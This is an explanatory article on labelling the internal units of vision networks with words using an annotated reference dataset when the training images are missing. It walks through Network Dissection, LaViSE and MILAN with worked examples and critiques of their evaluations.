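# Explaining a trained vision model with a reference dataset when its training data is unavailable

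## The problem of explaining a network whose training data is missing

A vision network is a program that uses millions of numerical weights to turn an image into an output, such as the name of the scene in a photograph. A training procedure sets these weights by adjusting them step by step over a large set of example images, called the training data. A person cannot understand the network by reading the weights. To explain a trained network, researchers run it on images, record what happens inside it, and look for matches between those records and things that people have words for.

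The obvious images to use when explaining a vision network are the ones it was trained on, but very often whoever has to explain it (an auditor, a hospital, a researcher at another institution) has the network and not the images. One solution is to use other images, which people have already annotated with words, to work out how the network's internal responses correspond to a vocabulary. The network being explained is called the target network, the substitute images are the reference dataset, and the procedure that turns internal responses into words is an explainer. Whether the explainer's words are true of the target network depends a good deal on how the reference dataset relates to the missing training images.

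### Layers, units and labels

A network processes an image in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. In a convolutional network, the kind for which researchers built most of the early labelling methods, a layer consists of filters. A filter slides over the layer's input and computes a number at each position, called an activation, which is higher the better the local pattern fits the filter. The grid of activations is the filter's activation map. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, has 512 filters in its last convolutional layer, and each produces a map of only 7 by 7 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Together, the 512 maps are the layer's features for that image. Some layers, including many in the newer transformer networks, have components called neurons that researchers read as a single number per image, with no map. The word "unit" covers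 both filters and neurons.

Labeling a unit with a word means claiming that the unit responds strongly where the named thing appears and weakly elsewhere. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of unit 13, which detects table lamps in a network trained to classify places. The network was given no labels for lamps. Detecting them apparently helps it recognize scenes such as bedrooms and hotel rooms, although the unit's label does not establish that. The label describes a correlation between what is in the picture and how the unit responds, and does not show how later layers use the response.

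### Why the training data may be missing

Companies withhold training images because they are commercially valuable, and holders of medical images also have to consider patients' privacy. A dataset's owner can also withdraw or delete it after training, and sometimes no one recorded what it contained.

The training data is only partly available for DINOv3, a family of vision networks that Meta released in August 2025. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, from which a clustering procedure selected a balanced subset of 1,689 million, named LVD-1689M. A further portion came from searching the same pool for images similar to those in chosen research datasets. Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) covers the trained weights, code and documentation, but does not mention training images. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues,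 2026) states that LVD-1689M is not publicly available, but still labels units of a DINOv3 network. Siméoni and colleagues also trained on public datasets, and 10% of the training used batches containing only images from ImageNet-1k, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object classes.

For some pathology networks, more is missing. These networks learn from whole-slide images, which are digitised microscope slides of tissue. *OpenMidnight* (Grandhi, Chihoub and colleagues, 2026) compares current models and lists the source of the slides as "Private" for several leading networks: 350,000 slides for UNI2-H, 3.1 million for Virchow2, more than 500,000 for H-Optimus-0 and 171,000 for GigaPath. The makers of H0-mini, a smaller network in the same comparison, used 6,100 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive. But they trained it by distillation, which means it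 learned to imitate another network, in this case H-Optimus-0, whose slides are private. So a network trained on public images can still carry over what another network learned from private ones.

A person who downloads a vision network today cannot count on getting its training images too, though the available figures cover AI models of all kinds and give no separate rate for vision networks. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, examined downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing model weights, and found that the share going to models that disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large developers out of 100 on what they disclose, reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 within a year and that training data is among the topics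 companies are most opaque about.

### Network Dissection

The simplest method that uses annotated images is Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017 and researchers still compare later methods with. It treats each unit as a crude image segmenter and identifies the concept that the unit segments best.

The annotated images come from Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled" dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections: ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset. It has 1,197 concepts, which include scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and eleven colours. For most concepts, a mask marks the pixels that show the concept, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The number of sample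 images per concept varies widely, with an average of 38 for a scene class and 854 for an object part.

For a given unit $k$ the procedure then runs as follows.

1. Run the target network on every Broden image $x$ and save the unit's activation map $A_k(x)$. This takes only forward passes: nobody retrains the network or computes gradients.
2. Pool the unit's activations over all positions in all images, and find the threshold $T_k$ that an activation exceeds with probability 0.005. Only the top half of one percent of the unit's responses count.
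3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the annotation masks by interpolation, and mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. This gives a binary mask $M_k(x)$, the region that the unit "selects".
4. Compare that region with the mask $L_c(x)$ of each concept $c$ by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one, with both counts summed over the dataset:

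$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. If the score exceeds 0.04, count the unit as a detector for $c$. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest score.

The sums in step 4 include only images that have at least one label of the same category as $c$. Otherwise, an image that annotators had labelled only for texture would count as containing no lamp.

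This example shows the arithmetic for an image of 4 by 4 pixels and a threshold of 2.0. In the enlarged activation map below, the pixels that annotators marked as "lamp" are in bold.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.9** | 0.0 |
| Row 2 | 0.3 | 2.6 | **2.9** | **0.4** |
| Row 3 | 0.2 | 2.4 | **3.1** | **0.5** |
| Row 4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | **2.2** | 0.1 |

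Five pixels reach the threshold and six belong to the lamp. Three pixels do both, so the union has 5 + 6 − 3 = 8 pixels and the IoU for this image is 3/8, or 0.375. A second image has no lamp, but the unit selects four pixels in it by mistake. A third has a lamp of twelve pixels, and the unit does not respond to it. Neither image adds to the intersection, but they increase the union to 8 + 4 + 12 = 24 pixels. The IoU over the three images is 3/24, or 0.125, which is lower because of the false alarms and the missed lamp but still well above the cut-off.

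A cut-off of 0.04 looks very low for a measure that runs from 0 to 1, but the threshold in step 2 partly explains this. A unit's mask covers roughly 0.5% of the total image area. If a concept covers a larger share $q$ of that area, a unit that fires only inside the concept can score at most $0.005/q$. The maximum score is 0.1 for a concept that fills 5% of the area, and no unit could pass for a concept that fills more than 12.5%. These limits are approximate because of the restriction to images with labels of the same category. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors in every network but leave the ranking of networks stable. This is reassuring for comparisons between networks, which were their main interest, but less so for judging whether a particular label is right.

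Bau and colleagues tested individual labels directly by showing raters the image patches that most excited each unit of AlexNet, an early convolutional network they had trained on scenes, and asking whether a given phrase described most of the patches. They included only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last of the five convolutional layers, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor first-layer result to Broden, whose words for colours and textures fit only a minority of the units there. In one disagreement, Network Dissection labelled a fourth-layer unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both descriptions fit the patches, but they would lead a reader to expect quite different behaviour from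 the unit on a picture of window blinds.

A more basic worry is that single units may be the wrong thing to label, since a network could spread each concept over many of them. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer by replacing them with randomly rotated mixtures of them. A rotation destroys no information, and a network that reverses it in the next step classifies exactly as before. But the number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%. Training had evidently aligned individual units with nameable concepts more than chance would, so the labels do reflect something about how the network organises its features.

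### The setting, and what the explainer has to work with

Yang, Kim and Joo (2022) define the problem formally in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*, as the starting point for LaViSE, an explainer that they train on annotated reference images. The target network $f$ is fully trained, and its weights stay fixed. Its training data $D$ is unknown and unavailable. The person explaining the network has the weights, can run any image through $f$ and can read the activations in every layer. They also have a reference dataset $B$, in which each image $x_i$ comes with a set of pairs $(t_j, M_j)$, where $t_j$ is a concept label and $M_j$ is a mask that shows where the concept is. The masks may be coarse. A mask fills the whole box if annotators drew only a box, and covers the whole image if they labelled only the image as a whole. The task is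 to describe the units of $f$ in words using only $B$.

Network Dissection already fits this description. Its threshold, masks and scores all come from Broden, and it does not use the training data $D$. Yang and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that it requires a known training dataset, and to count not needing one as an advantage of their own method. In one of their own comparisons, they run Network Dissection with Broden on a network trained on Places365, a separate collection of scene photographs. A narrower version of their criticism is correct, because the method can label units only with concepts that the annotated dataset contains. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for unit labels, also reports this limit.

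All of the quantities are computed from the reference images, so the images can introduce errors into any of them. A unit's threshold, for example, is computed from its responses to Broden, and another dataset would give a different threshold. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) call the reference dataset a "probe" dataset and note that it is typically not the training dataset. They observe that people have chosen probe datasets almost entirely by which ones have concept labels. Similarity to $D$ has had little influence on the choice.

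Some explainers cannot work in this setting. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) train a second network to produce attribution masks, which show the parts of an image that a classifier relies on for each class. During training, the frozen classifier processes each image twice, once with only the region selected by the mask visible and once with that region removed. The training loss favors masks that yield the correct class in the first case and an uncertain prediction in the second, and further terms keep the masks small and smooth. Stalder and colleagues use the classifier's own training images and their labels, and they assume that the classifier performs very well on those images, since its mistakes would otherwise distort the second network's training. They mention that the classifier's predictions could replace the labels, but the method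 would still need images on which those predictions are reliable.

Stalder and colleagues' method therefore needs $D$ and its class labels but no pixel-level annotation, while Network Dissection needs dense annotation but does not require $D$. The first produces an attribution mask marking the parts of an image the classifier used, and the second labels an internal component with a word for what it responds to.

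How much the absence of $D$ hurts depends on what else the person knows about it. Yang and colleagues consider two situations, one with a list of the concepts that can occur in $D$ and one without. Practice supplies at least two more, and the four run from least access to most:

- The person knows nothing about $D$. A file of weights with no documentation is the plain case, and any choice of reference dataset is then a guess.
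- The person has a list of the concepts in $D$ but none of its images. A classifier gives away part of such a list, because its outputs have names. The part can be small: the names of 365 scene classes reveal that $D$ contained bedrooms, and do not mention lamps.
- The person has unlabelled images from the same domain as $D$, though not $D$ itself. Someone who studies UNI2-H cannot obtain its 350,000 slides but can download public ones from TCGA. Running the target network on these and on the reference dataset shows whether the two sets produce similar activations, which no list of names can do.
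- The person has $D$, but nobody has annotated it with concepts. Yang and colleagues built such a case from about 80,000 Facebook photographs by US politicians, with labels for the politician's gender and party and none for what the pictures show. The person can look up which training images excite a unit most, and needs the reference dataset only as a source of words.

DINOv3 does not fit neatly into any of these. Its training data includes ImageNet, which is public and has class labels, and Instagram images, which are unavailable. There is no record of which part of the data influenced a given unit.

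## LaViSE, an explainer trained on annotated reference images

Network Dissection compares each unit with each annotated concept and keeps the best match, so it can only return concept names that are in the reference dataset. LaViSE (Latent Visual Semantic Explainer), by Yang and colleagues, instead uses the reference dataset to train a model that maps the target network's features to a point in a space of word vectors. Any word near that point can become a label. This allows a much larger vocabulary, but the explanations also depend on a second trained model, which makes errors of its own.

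### Training the explainer

The word vectors come from GloVe, a published table that gives 300 numbers for each of 400,000 words. Its makers computed the numbers from six billion words of text, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. But words with similar vectors may name things that look different. Frome, Corrado and colleagues used related vectors in *DeViSE*, an earlier system that links images to word vectors. The nine terms closest to "car" included "dealership" as well as "automobile" and "pickup truck".

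For each image in the reference dataset, training then goes as follows.

1. Run the image through the target network up to the layer of interest and save the features $F$, a stack of activation maps with one map per filter.
2. Take one of the image's concept labels, $t$, and shrink its mask $M$ to the size of the activation maps.
3. Multiply every activation map by the shrunken mask. This sets all activations outside the concept's region to zero and gives the masked features $F \odot M$.
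4. Feed the masked features to the explainer, which outputs a vector $\hat v$ in the GloVe space.
5. Compute a loss that is low when $\hat v$ is closer to the word vector of $t$ than to the word vectors of the reference dataset's other concepts.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the image's other labels, then adjust the explainer's weights to reduce the loss.

LaViSE never changes the target network's weights. Frome and colleagues adjusted their vision network too in the later stages of training, which typically raised accuracy by one to three percentage points. LaViSE can't do the same, because that would change the network it is meant to explain.

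The masks separate objects only roughly. In the last layer of ResNet-18, each of the 7 by 7 cells stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels, so a lamp 60 pixels wide fills about four cells. Each activation also depends on a much larger part of the image than its block, because earlier layers combine information from neighbouring areas. The features inside the lamp's region therefore contain traces of the bed next to it, which the explainer can learn to associate with the word "lamp". If annotators labelled only whole images, the mask removes nothing, so an image labelled with both "lamp" and "bed" gives the explainer identical inputs with two different correct answers.

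### The hinge rank loss

Yang and colleagues adapted their loss from DeViSE. For one masked region with the correct label $t$, it is

$$\ell(\hat v, t) = \sum_{c \neq t} \max\left(0,\; 1 - v_t^\top \hat v + v_c^\top \hat v\right)$$

where $v_t$ is the word vector of the correct label and $c$ runs over all the other concept labels in the reference dataset. Yang and colleagues state that they normalise the vectors to length 1. If this includes the explainer's output, each product is a cosine similarity, which equals 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A competing word adds nothing to the loss if the output's similarity to the correct word exceeds its similarity to the competitor by at least 1. That required lead is the margin.

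A margin of 1 is very hard to meet for quantities that cannot exceed 1. For example, suppose the correct label is "sofa" and there are three word vectors in two dimensions, with "sofa" at (1, 0), "couch" at (0.96, 0.28) and "tree" at (0, 1). The table gives the loss for four possible outputs, with LaViSE's margin of 1 and with the margin of 0.1 that Frome and colleagues used.

| Output $\hat v$ | Similarity to "sofa" | Similarity to "couch" | Similarity to "tree" | Loss, margin 1 | Loss, margin 0.1 |
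|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), exactly "sofa" | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| (0.96, 0.28), exactly "couch" | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| (0, 1), exactly "tree" | 0.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 3.28 | 1.48 |
| (0.8, −0.6), no word | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

In the first row the output is perfect, but "couch" still adds 1 − 1 + 0.96 = 0.96 to the loss. With a margin of 1, any competitor with a positive similarity to the correct word adds to the loss of a perfect output, while with a margin of 0.1 only competitors with a similarity above 0.9 do.

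The loss ranks the three words sensibly, since it is much lower for "couch" than for "tree". But the last row has a lower loss than the perfect answer, because the output has moved away from "couch" and lost some of its similarity to "sofa" as a result. This happens because, as long as a group of competitors all contribute to the loss, the output that minimises their contribution points along $v_t$ minus the average of their vectors. A real reference dataset has dozens or hundreds of competitors whose vectors point in many directions. Much of their average should cancel out, so the distortion is probably milder than it is here.

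Yang and colleagues trained LaViSE on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which annotators drew boxes around objects and named them. Before training, they merged categories that shared a synset, a set of synonymous terms. This would have removed some pairs like "sofa" and "couch", but not pairs that are only related, such as "car" and "truck", whose vectors are also similar. Frome and colleagues reduced the problem further by stopping the sum at the first competitor that violated the margin, whereas LaViSE's algorithm adds up all of them.

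Frome and colleagues thought that a wide range of margins would work. They had better evidence for using a ranking loss. When they instead minimised the squared distance between the output and the correct word vector, accuracy fell by about half. They suggest this is because the final step is a search for the nearest word, and a distance loss doesn't measure whether a wrong word is even nearer.

### A separate explainer for each network and layer

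Yang and colleagues describe LaViSE as applicable to any trained convolutional network, and write that it transfers its mapping to a new domain. They apply this mapping, from one network's features to words, to new images and new words. The mapping does not carry over to another network, because the explainer's input is a stack of activation maps in a fixed order that has meaning only for the network that produced it. If someone trains the same architecture twice from different random starting weights, filter 37 may respond to lamps in one copy and to grass in the other, so an explainer fitted to the first copy would produce nonsense for the second.

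Each layer also needs its own explainer. To compare the four main blocks of ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, Yang and colleagues trained one explainer per block. The code that Yang, Kim and Joo (2022) released under a slightly different title, *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Unsupervised Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*, has one script for training an explainer and another for explaining a filter. To explain a new network, users must first run the training script with annotated images. Network Dissection doesn't train an explainer, so a poor label from it can't be the result of a badly trained one.

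### Filter attention

During training, the explainer receives the activations of all filters within a region. To label a single filter, the obvious approach is to keep that filter's map and set all the others to zero. Yang and colleagues report that this performs very poorly, possibly because many filters capture a visual feature jointly. Their alternative, filter attention, keeps every filter and scales each one by how closely its map resembles the map of the filter they want to explain. For a target filter $u$ and any filter $k$,

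$$F_k^{\mathrm{att}} = a(F_u, F_k)\, F_k, \qquad a(F_u, F_k) = \frac{F_u \cdot F_k}{\lVert F_u \rVert\, \lVert F_k \rVert}$$

where $a$ is the cosine similarity of the two maps, each written out as one long list of numbers. Here is the calculation for three filters with maps of 2 by 2, listed from top left to bottom right, where filter 1 is the one to explain.

| Filter | Activation map | Weight $a$ | Rescaled map |
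|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 0, 0, 4) | 12 / (4 × 5) = 0.6 | (1.8, 0, 0, 2.4) |
| 3 | (0, 5, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

Filter 3 responds in a different place from filter 1, so it contributes nothing. Filter 2 overlaps with filter 1 in the top left corner, so it stays at 60% of its strength, including its response of 2.4 in the bottom right, where filter 1 has no response.

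The remaining 2.4 is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the target filter's map "serves as a spatial attention". Spatial attention normally means weighting locations, but the printed formula weights whole filters. If each map were instead multiplied cell by cell with filter 1's map, scaled to (1, 0, 0, 0), filter 2 would become (3, 0, 0, 0) and its bottom right response would disappear. The word "spatial" may refer only to how the similarity is computed, since two maps are similar when they respond in the same places. The two versions can give the explainer quite different inputs, so anyone reimplementing the method should check which one the inference script in Yang and colleagues' repository uses.

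Either way, the label also depends on the activity of other filters, possibly to a large extent. Suppose that each of the other 511 filters in ResNet-18's last layer had a map of the same overall size as the target filter's and a similarity of 0.3 to it. After rescaling, the target filter would account for only about 2% of the total squared activation. Doubling its response would not change the other filters' weights, because cosine similarity ignores scale. A LaViSE label is therefore best read as a description of what the layer represents when the target filter is active, with an emphasis on the filters that respond in the same places. It is weaker evidence of what the filter itself detects, and it does not show that removing the filter would remove the concept from the network.

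Yang and colleagues' reason for allowing this is reasonable if concepts are spread over many filters, but the failure of the single-filter approach does not show that they are. An explainer trained only on inputs with hundreds of active filters would probably do badly on an input with one active filter, even if that filter detected lamps perfectly. Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment, in which mixing the units destroyed most of the matches with concepts, suggests that individual units carry a good deal of meaning.

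Filter attention also produces inputs that differ from those used in training. It gives each filter a different strength and sets nothing outside the region to zero, whereas the training inputs kept every filter at full strength inside a region and at zero outside it. Whether this matters in practice has to be tested, and in their experiments Yang and colleagues also tried a form of masking that stays closer to the training inputs.

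### Choosing the words

To choose a filter's final label, Yang and colleagues take the $p$ images that activate it most, apply filter attention to each and obtain one output vector per image. For each vector, they collect the $s$ words with the highest cosine similarity. They rank the resulting $s \times p$ words by frequency and let the user decide how many of the top words to keep. They found that values of $p$ from 5 to 25 work well and that $s$ makes little difference.

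Suppose that $p$ is 4 and $s$ is 2, and the images yield "lamp, lampshade", "lamp, bedroom", "bedroom, lamp" and "lamp, window". "Lamp" occurs four times and "bedroom" twice, so the label begins "lamp, bedroom". The vote filters out words that come up for only one odd image, but not words for an object's usual surroundings, because those also recur across images. The similarity scores are not used after the words have been collected, so a word that comes second for every image beats one that comes first for half of them.

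In principle, the candidates are all 400,000 words in GloVe, many of which name nothing visible. But Yang and colleagues provide with their code a list of entities they used to discover new concepts, so at least for that purpose, the search seems to have covered only that list.

### Comparison with Network Dissection

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on networks trained on Places365, ImageNet and MS COCO. MS COCO contains more than 200,000 everyday photographs, with pixel masks for 80 kinds of object. For each filter, crowdworkers looked at 15 reference images with the most active regions highlighted and judged whether the label fitted. At least three people rated each filter, and the reported score is the median rating for each filter, averaged across filters. In the table, precision refers to the first word only, and "layer 4" and "layer 3" are the last and second-to-last of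 the four main blocks.

| Target network | Training data | Reference dataset | Precision, Network Dissection | Precision, LaViSE | Raters preferring Network Dissection | Raters preferring LaViSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, layer 4 | Places365 | Broden | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, layer 4 | COCO | COCO | 0.42 | 0.70 | 12% | 49% |
| ResNet-50, layer 4 | COCO | COCO | 0.38 | 0.68 | 12% | 48% |
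| ResNet-50, layer 4 | ImageNet | Visual Genome | 0.24 | 0.46 | 18% | 42% |
| ResNet-50, layer 3 | ImageNet | Visual Genome | 0.20 | 0.26 | 12% | 28% |

LaViSE has the higher precision in every row, but its lead varies greatly. The lead is smallest, at 0.04, when Network Dissection uses Broden, the dataset Bau and colleagues built for it. If raters judged all 512 filters and the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.03, so this lead could be partly chance. Raters' preferences in the same row favour LaViSE more clearly, but LaViSE can give several words, while Network Dissection gives only one, and raters may prefer a fuller description.

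With COCO, the lead grows to 0.28 and 0.30. Network Dissection then has only 80 object names and no words for colours, textures or parts, so it gives a wrong name or none to a filter that responds to anything else. LaViSE trains on the same 80 names but can output other words, so much of its advantage may come from its larger vocabulary. These results do not show whether LaViSE would still perform better if both methods used the same vocabulary.

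Even for the better method, between about a quarter and three quarters of the labels were wrong or unconvincing, depending on the table row. LaViSE's first word for a filter in the last block of the ImageNet network is likely to mislead readers more than half the time.

### Which part of the method does the work

To find out what filter attention contributes, Yang and colleagues kept the trained explainer and changed only its input. In the "whole image" condition, the explainer received all the features of each top-activating image. In the "image masking" condition, they blacked out the parts of the image where the filter's response was below its threshold, then ran the result through the target network. In the "activation masking" condition, they kept the image intact and set the features to zero outside the filter's active region. This input is the closest to what the explainer received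 in training. The table gives the precision of the first word, as judged by human raters.

| Target network and reference dataset | Whole image | Image masking | Activation masking | Filter attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, layer 4, COCO with COCO | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-18, layer 4, ImageNet with Visual Genome | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50, layer 4, ImageNet with Visual Genome | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
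| ResNet-50, layer 3, ImageNet with Visual Genome | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

On COCO, the whole-image condition, which uses the filter only to pick the images, scores 0.66, only 0.04 below the full method. A procedure can therefore achieve most of LaViSE's score on COCO by describing what is in the pictures, without using any information about where in them the filter responds. This makes a high score in this setting poor evidence that the label describes the filter specifically.

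The whole-image condition performs much worse with Visual Genome. Its photographs are more densely annotated, with up to 47 categories in one image, so a description of the whole scene seldom includes what is in the highlighted patch. Focusing on the filter is therefore essential, and filter attention outperforms activation masking by about 0.1 in layer 4. The concern about unfamiliar inputs thus does not seem serious, at least in that layer. The lead shrinks to 0.02 in layer 3, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the method being better able to exploit joint activity among filters in upper layers.

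They also scored the labels automatically. For each top-activating image, they compared the filter's active region with every annotation mask and treated a concept as correct if the intersection over union exceeded 0.04, the same cut-off as in Network Dissection. Recall is the share of these correct concepts that appear among the label's top words. If the masks for "lamp", "table" and "wall" exceed the cut-off and the top five words include "lamp" and "table" but not "wall", recall for that image is 2/3. Wrong words don't lower recall, and synonyms count as misses.

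Yang and colleagues explain that human scores are generally higher than automatic ones because people accept synonyms. This fits the results for ResNet-50's layer 4, where recall for five words is 0.583 by human judgment and 0.226 automatically. But for ResNet-18 with the same pair of datasets, the automatic score is higher, at 0.273 compared with 0.159 by human judgment. Something besides synonyms must separate the two measures, so it would be unwise to use the automatic one as a substitute for human raters.

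For ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet and explained with Visual Genome, automatic recall falls steadily towards the input:

| Layer | Recall, top 5 words | Recall, top 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 0.226 | 0.373 |
| Layer 3 | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Layer 2 | 0.086 | 0.181 |
| Layer 1 | 0.042 | 0.092 |

A control with random weights scored lower still, at 0.009 for five words. The decline in early layers is to be expected if they respond to edges and textures, which have few good names. The choice of reference dataset probably adds to it. Yang and colleagues used Visual Genome annotations, which are boxes around objects, and the small patches that activate an early filter seldom match these boxes. The automatic test therefore often has no correct answer for these filters. A reference dataset with texture and colour labels, such as Broden, would test the early layers more fairly.

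### Whether Network Dissection needs the training data

Yang and colleagues claim that Network Dissection needs a known training dataset. This is wrong for both the Places365 network and the ImageNet network, on which they ran Network Dissection with Visual Genome. They seem to have confused the training dataset with the annotated dataset, which does limit Network Dissection's vocabulary.

The original experiments contradict the claim on a larger scale. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the extended version of the 2017 paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) applied the same procedure, with the same Broden images, to networks trained on ImageNet, on two versions of Places and on a mixture of the two. They did the same for networks trained without human labels, for example by solving image puzzles or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, and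 for one with random weights and no training data. The results were sensible even for a network trained to add colour to grey images, in which Bau and colleagues found almost no colour detectors.

Yang and colleagues also used LaViSE to study pretraining, in which a network learns from one dataset before training on another. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on COCO, one from random weights and one pretrained on ImageNet. The networks had comparable accuracy, but LaViSE found 219 concepts in the pretrained one and 150 in the other. Yang and colleagues write that existing methods do not suit this analysis because they would miss the concepts that came from pretraining. That is true of Network Dissection if it has only COCO's 80 names, but with Broden's 1,197 it can detect many of these concepts. Zhou and colleagues used it to study how units change when a network moves from one dataset to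 another.

### Why the scores do not measure the effect of missing data

For ResNet-50's layer 4, LaViSE's precision is 0.68 in the COCO rows, where the reference dataset is the training dataset, and 0.46 in the ImageNet rows, where it is not. The gap of 0.22 is not necessarily the effect of lacking the training images, although Yang and colleagues lean toward that reading when they explain that all methods did better on COCO because the reference and training datasets were the same.

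These rows differ in too many other ways to support that reading. COCO has 80 categories, whereas Visual Genome has 1,208 even after Yang and colleagues removed those with fewer than 100 training images. COCO marks objects pixel by pixel, while Visual Genome uses boxes, which include background. In the Visual Genome experiments, Yang and colleagues also withheld 30% of the categories from training to see whether the explainer could find words for them. The target networks differ too. The COCO network had learned to recognise the same 80 categories that later served as concept labels, so its last layer was bound to separate them well. The ImageNet network had learned 1,000 other classes.

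Network Dissection's precision also drops, from 0.38 to 0.24, although it trains no mapping that could fail to transfer. This suggests that a harder labelling task is at least part of the cause. The Places365 results also don't fit a simple explanation based on domain shift, because both methods had their highest precision on that network even though its reference dataset, Broden, was not its training data. Isolating domain shift would require changing only the images while keeping the network, concept list and annotation style the same.

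A more basic gap in the evidence is that the 15 images raters saw for each filter, and the annotation masks used to compute recall, came from the reference dataset. For the networks trained on ImageNet and Places365, the results therefore measure whether a label fits the filter's behaviour on reference images, not on the images the network was trained on. Suppose a filter in the ImageNet network responds to the ears of a particular dog breed. If Visual Genome has few such dogs, the filter's top-activating images there might show brown cushions, and raters would rightly accept "cushion" as a label. The label would get a perfect score but wrongly describe what the filter learned to detect. Yang and colleagues could have tested for this by having raters judge the same labels on top-activating training images, since ImageNet and Places365 are public.

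The paper is also inconsistent about the activation thresholds, which it defines over the images of $D$, the training data it elsewhere says is inaccessible. This may be a notation error, since someone without $D$ has to compute the thresholds on the reference dataset.

One experiment does compare LaViSE's labels with a network's training data, though indirectly. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell images of men from images of women in COCO, then used LaViSE to label its filters. For each label, they computed the share of men among the images that activated the filters with that label, and compared it with the share of men among COCO images annotated with the same or a similar object. For instance, the share among images that activated the "tennis" filters should be similar to the share among images annotated with "tennis racket". They report that the two sets of shares were highly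 correlated.

This is some evidence that the labels fit the training images, since a "tennis" filter that responded to kitchens would probably show a different balance of men and women. The test is loose because unrelated concepts can have the same balance. One filter received the words "white", "baseball" and "sleeve", with "white" ranked first, and was active on people who were not playing baseball. Its share of men alone could not have shown which of the three words was right.

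Yang and colleagues applied the same procedure to their Facebook photographs of US politicians and concluded that men tended to post pictures of large crowds and women pictures of signs. This conclusion depends on LaViSE having correctly labelled the filters it called "crowd" and "sign", and the photographs have no object annotations to check those labels against.

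## Other explainers that learn from borrowed images

LaViSE needs new training on annotated images for every target network. Other researchers have trained a captioner that works for any network, or a translator between a vision network and a language model. Some train nothing and rely on an existing model that links pictures to words. These designs differ in what needs training, which images the training uses, and how much of the result is reusable on another target network.

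### MILAN

A person can look at the images that most strongly activate a unit and say what they have in common, without knowing anything about the network. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces MILAN ("mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons"), a captioning model that imitates this. It was trained on crowdworkers' descriptions of about 20,000 units from seven "seed" networks. Four were AlexNet and ResNet-152 classifiers, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places365. Two were BigGAN image generators trained on the same two datasets, and the last was DINO, a transformer trained on ImageNet without labels.

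For each unit, Hernandez and colleagues took the 15 images that activated it most strongly and highlighted the regions where its activation was in its top 1%. Three people each wrote a sentence describing what the regions had in common. They could use any words, so the descriptions include phrases such as "the edge of two round things next to each other", which no list of object names would contain.

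The trained captioner takes 15 images with highlighted regions and encodes them with its own ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet. The target network only determines which regions the captioner describes, and the captioner does not receive the target's features, so MILAN can label a new network without further training.

The most probable caption is often a bland one that would suit many units. Hernandez and colleagues therefore look for the description $d$ that has the highest pointwise mutual information with the unit's set of regions $E$:

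$$\mathrm{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the captioner's probability for the description given these regions, and $p(d)$ is the probability that people would use the description whatever the unit. A separate language model estimates $p(d)$ from the text of the human descriptions. The subtraction penalises phrases that fit every unit. At full strength it also penalises ordinary words such as "the" and produces garbled text, so the final version multiplies the second term by 0.2. The final version also considers only 50 candidates, which come from a search through the captioner's likely outputs. The following example uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

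| Description | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | Full subtraction | Weighted by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.61 | −1.52 |
| "dog noses" | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 4.79 | −1.29 |
| "noses dog snout" | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 6.91 | −5.99 |

The captioner alone would choose "animals" and the full subtraction would choose the garbled phrase, while the weighted score is highest for "dog noses".

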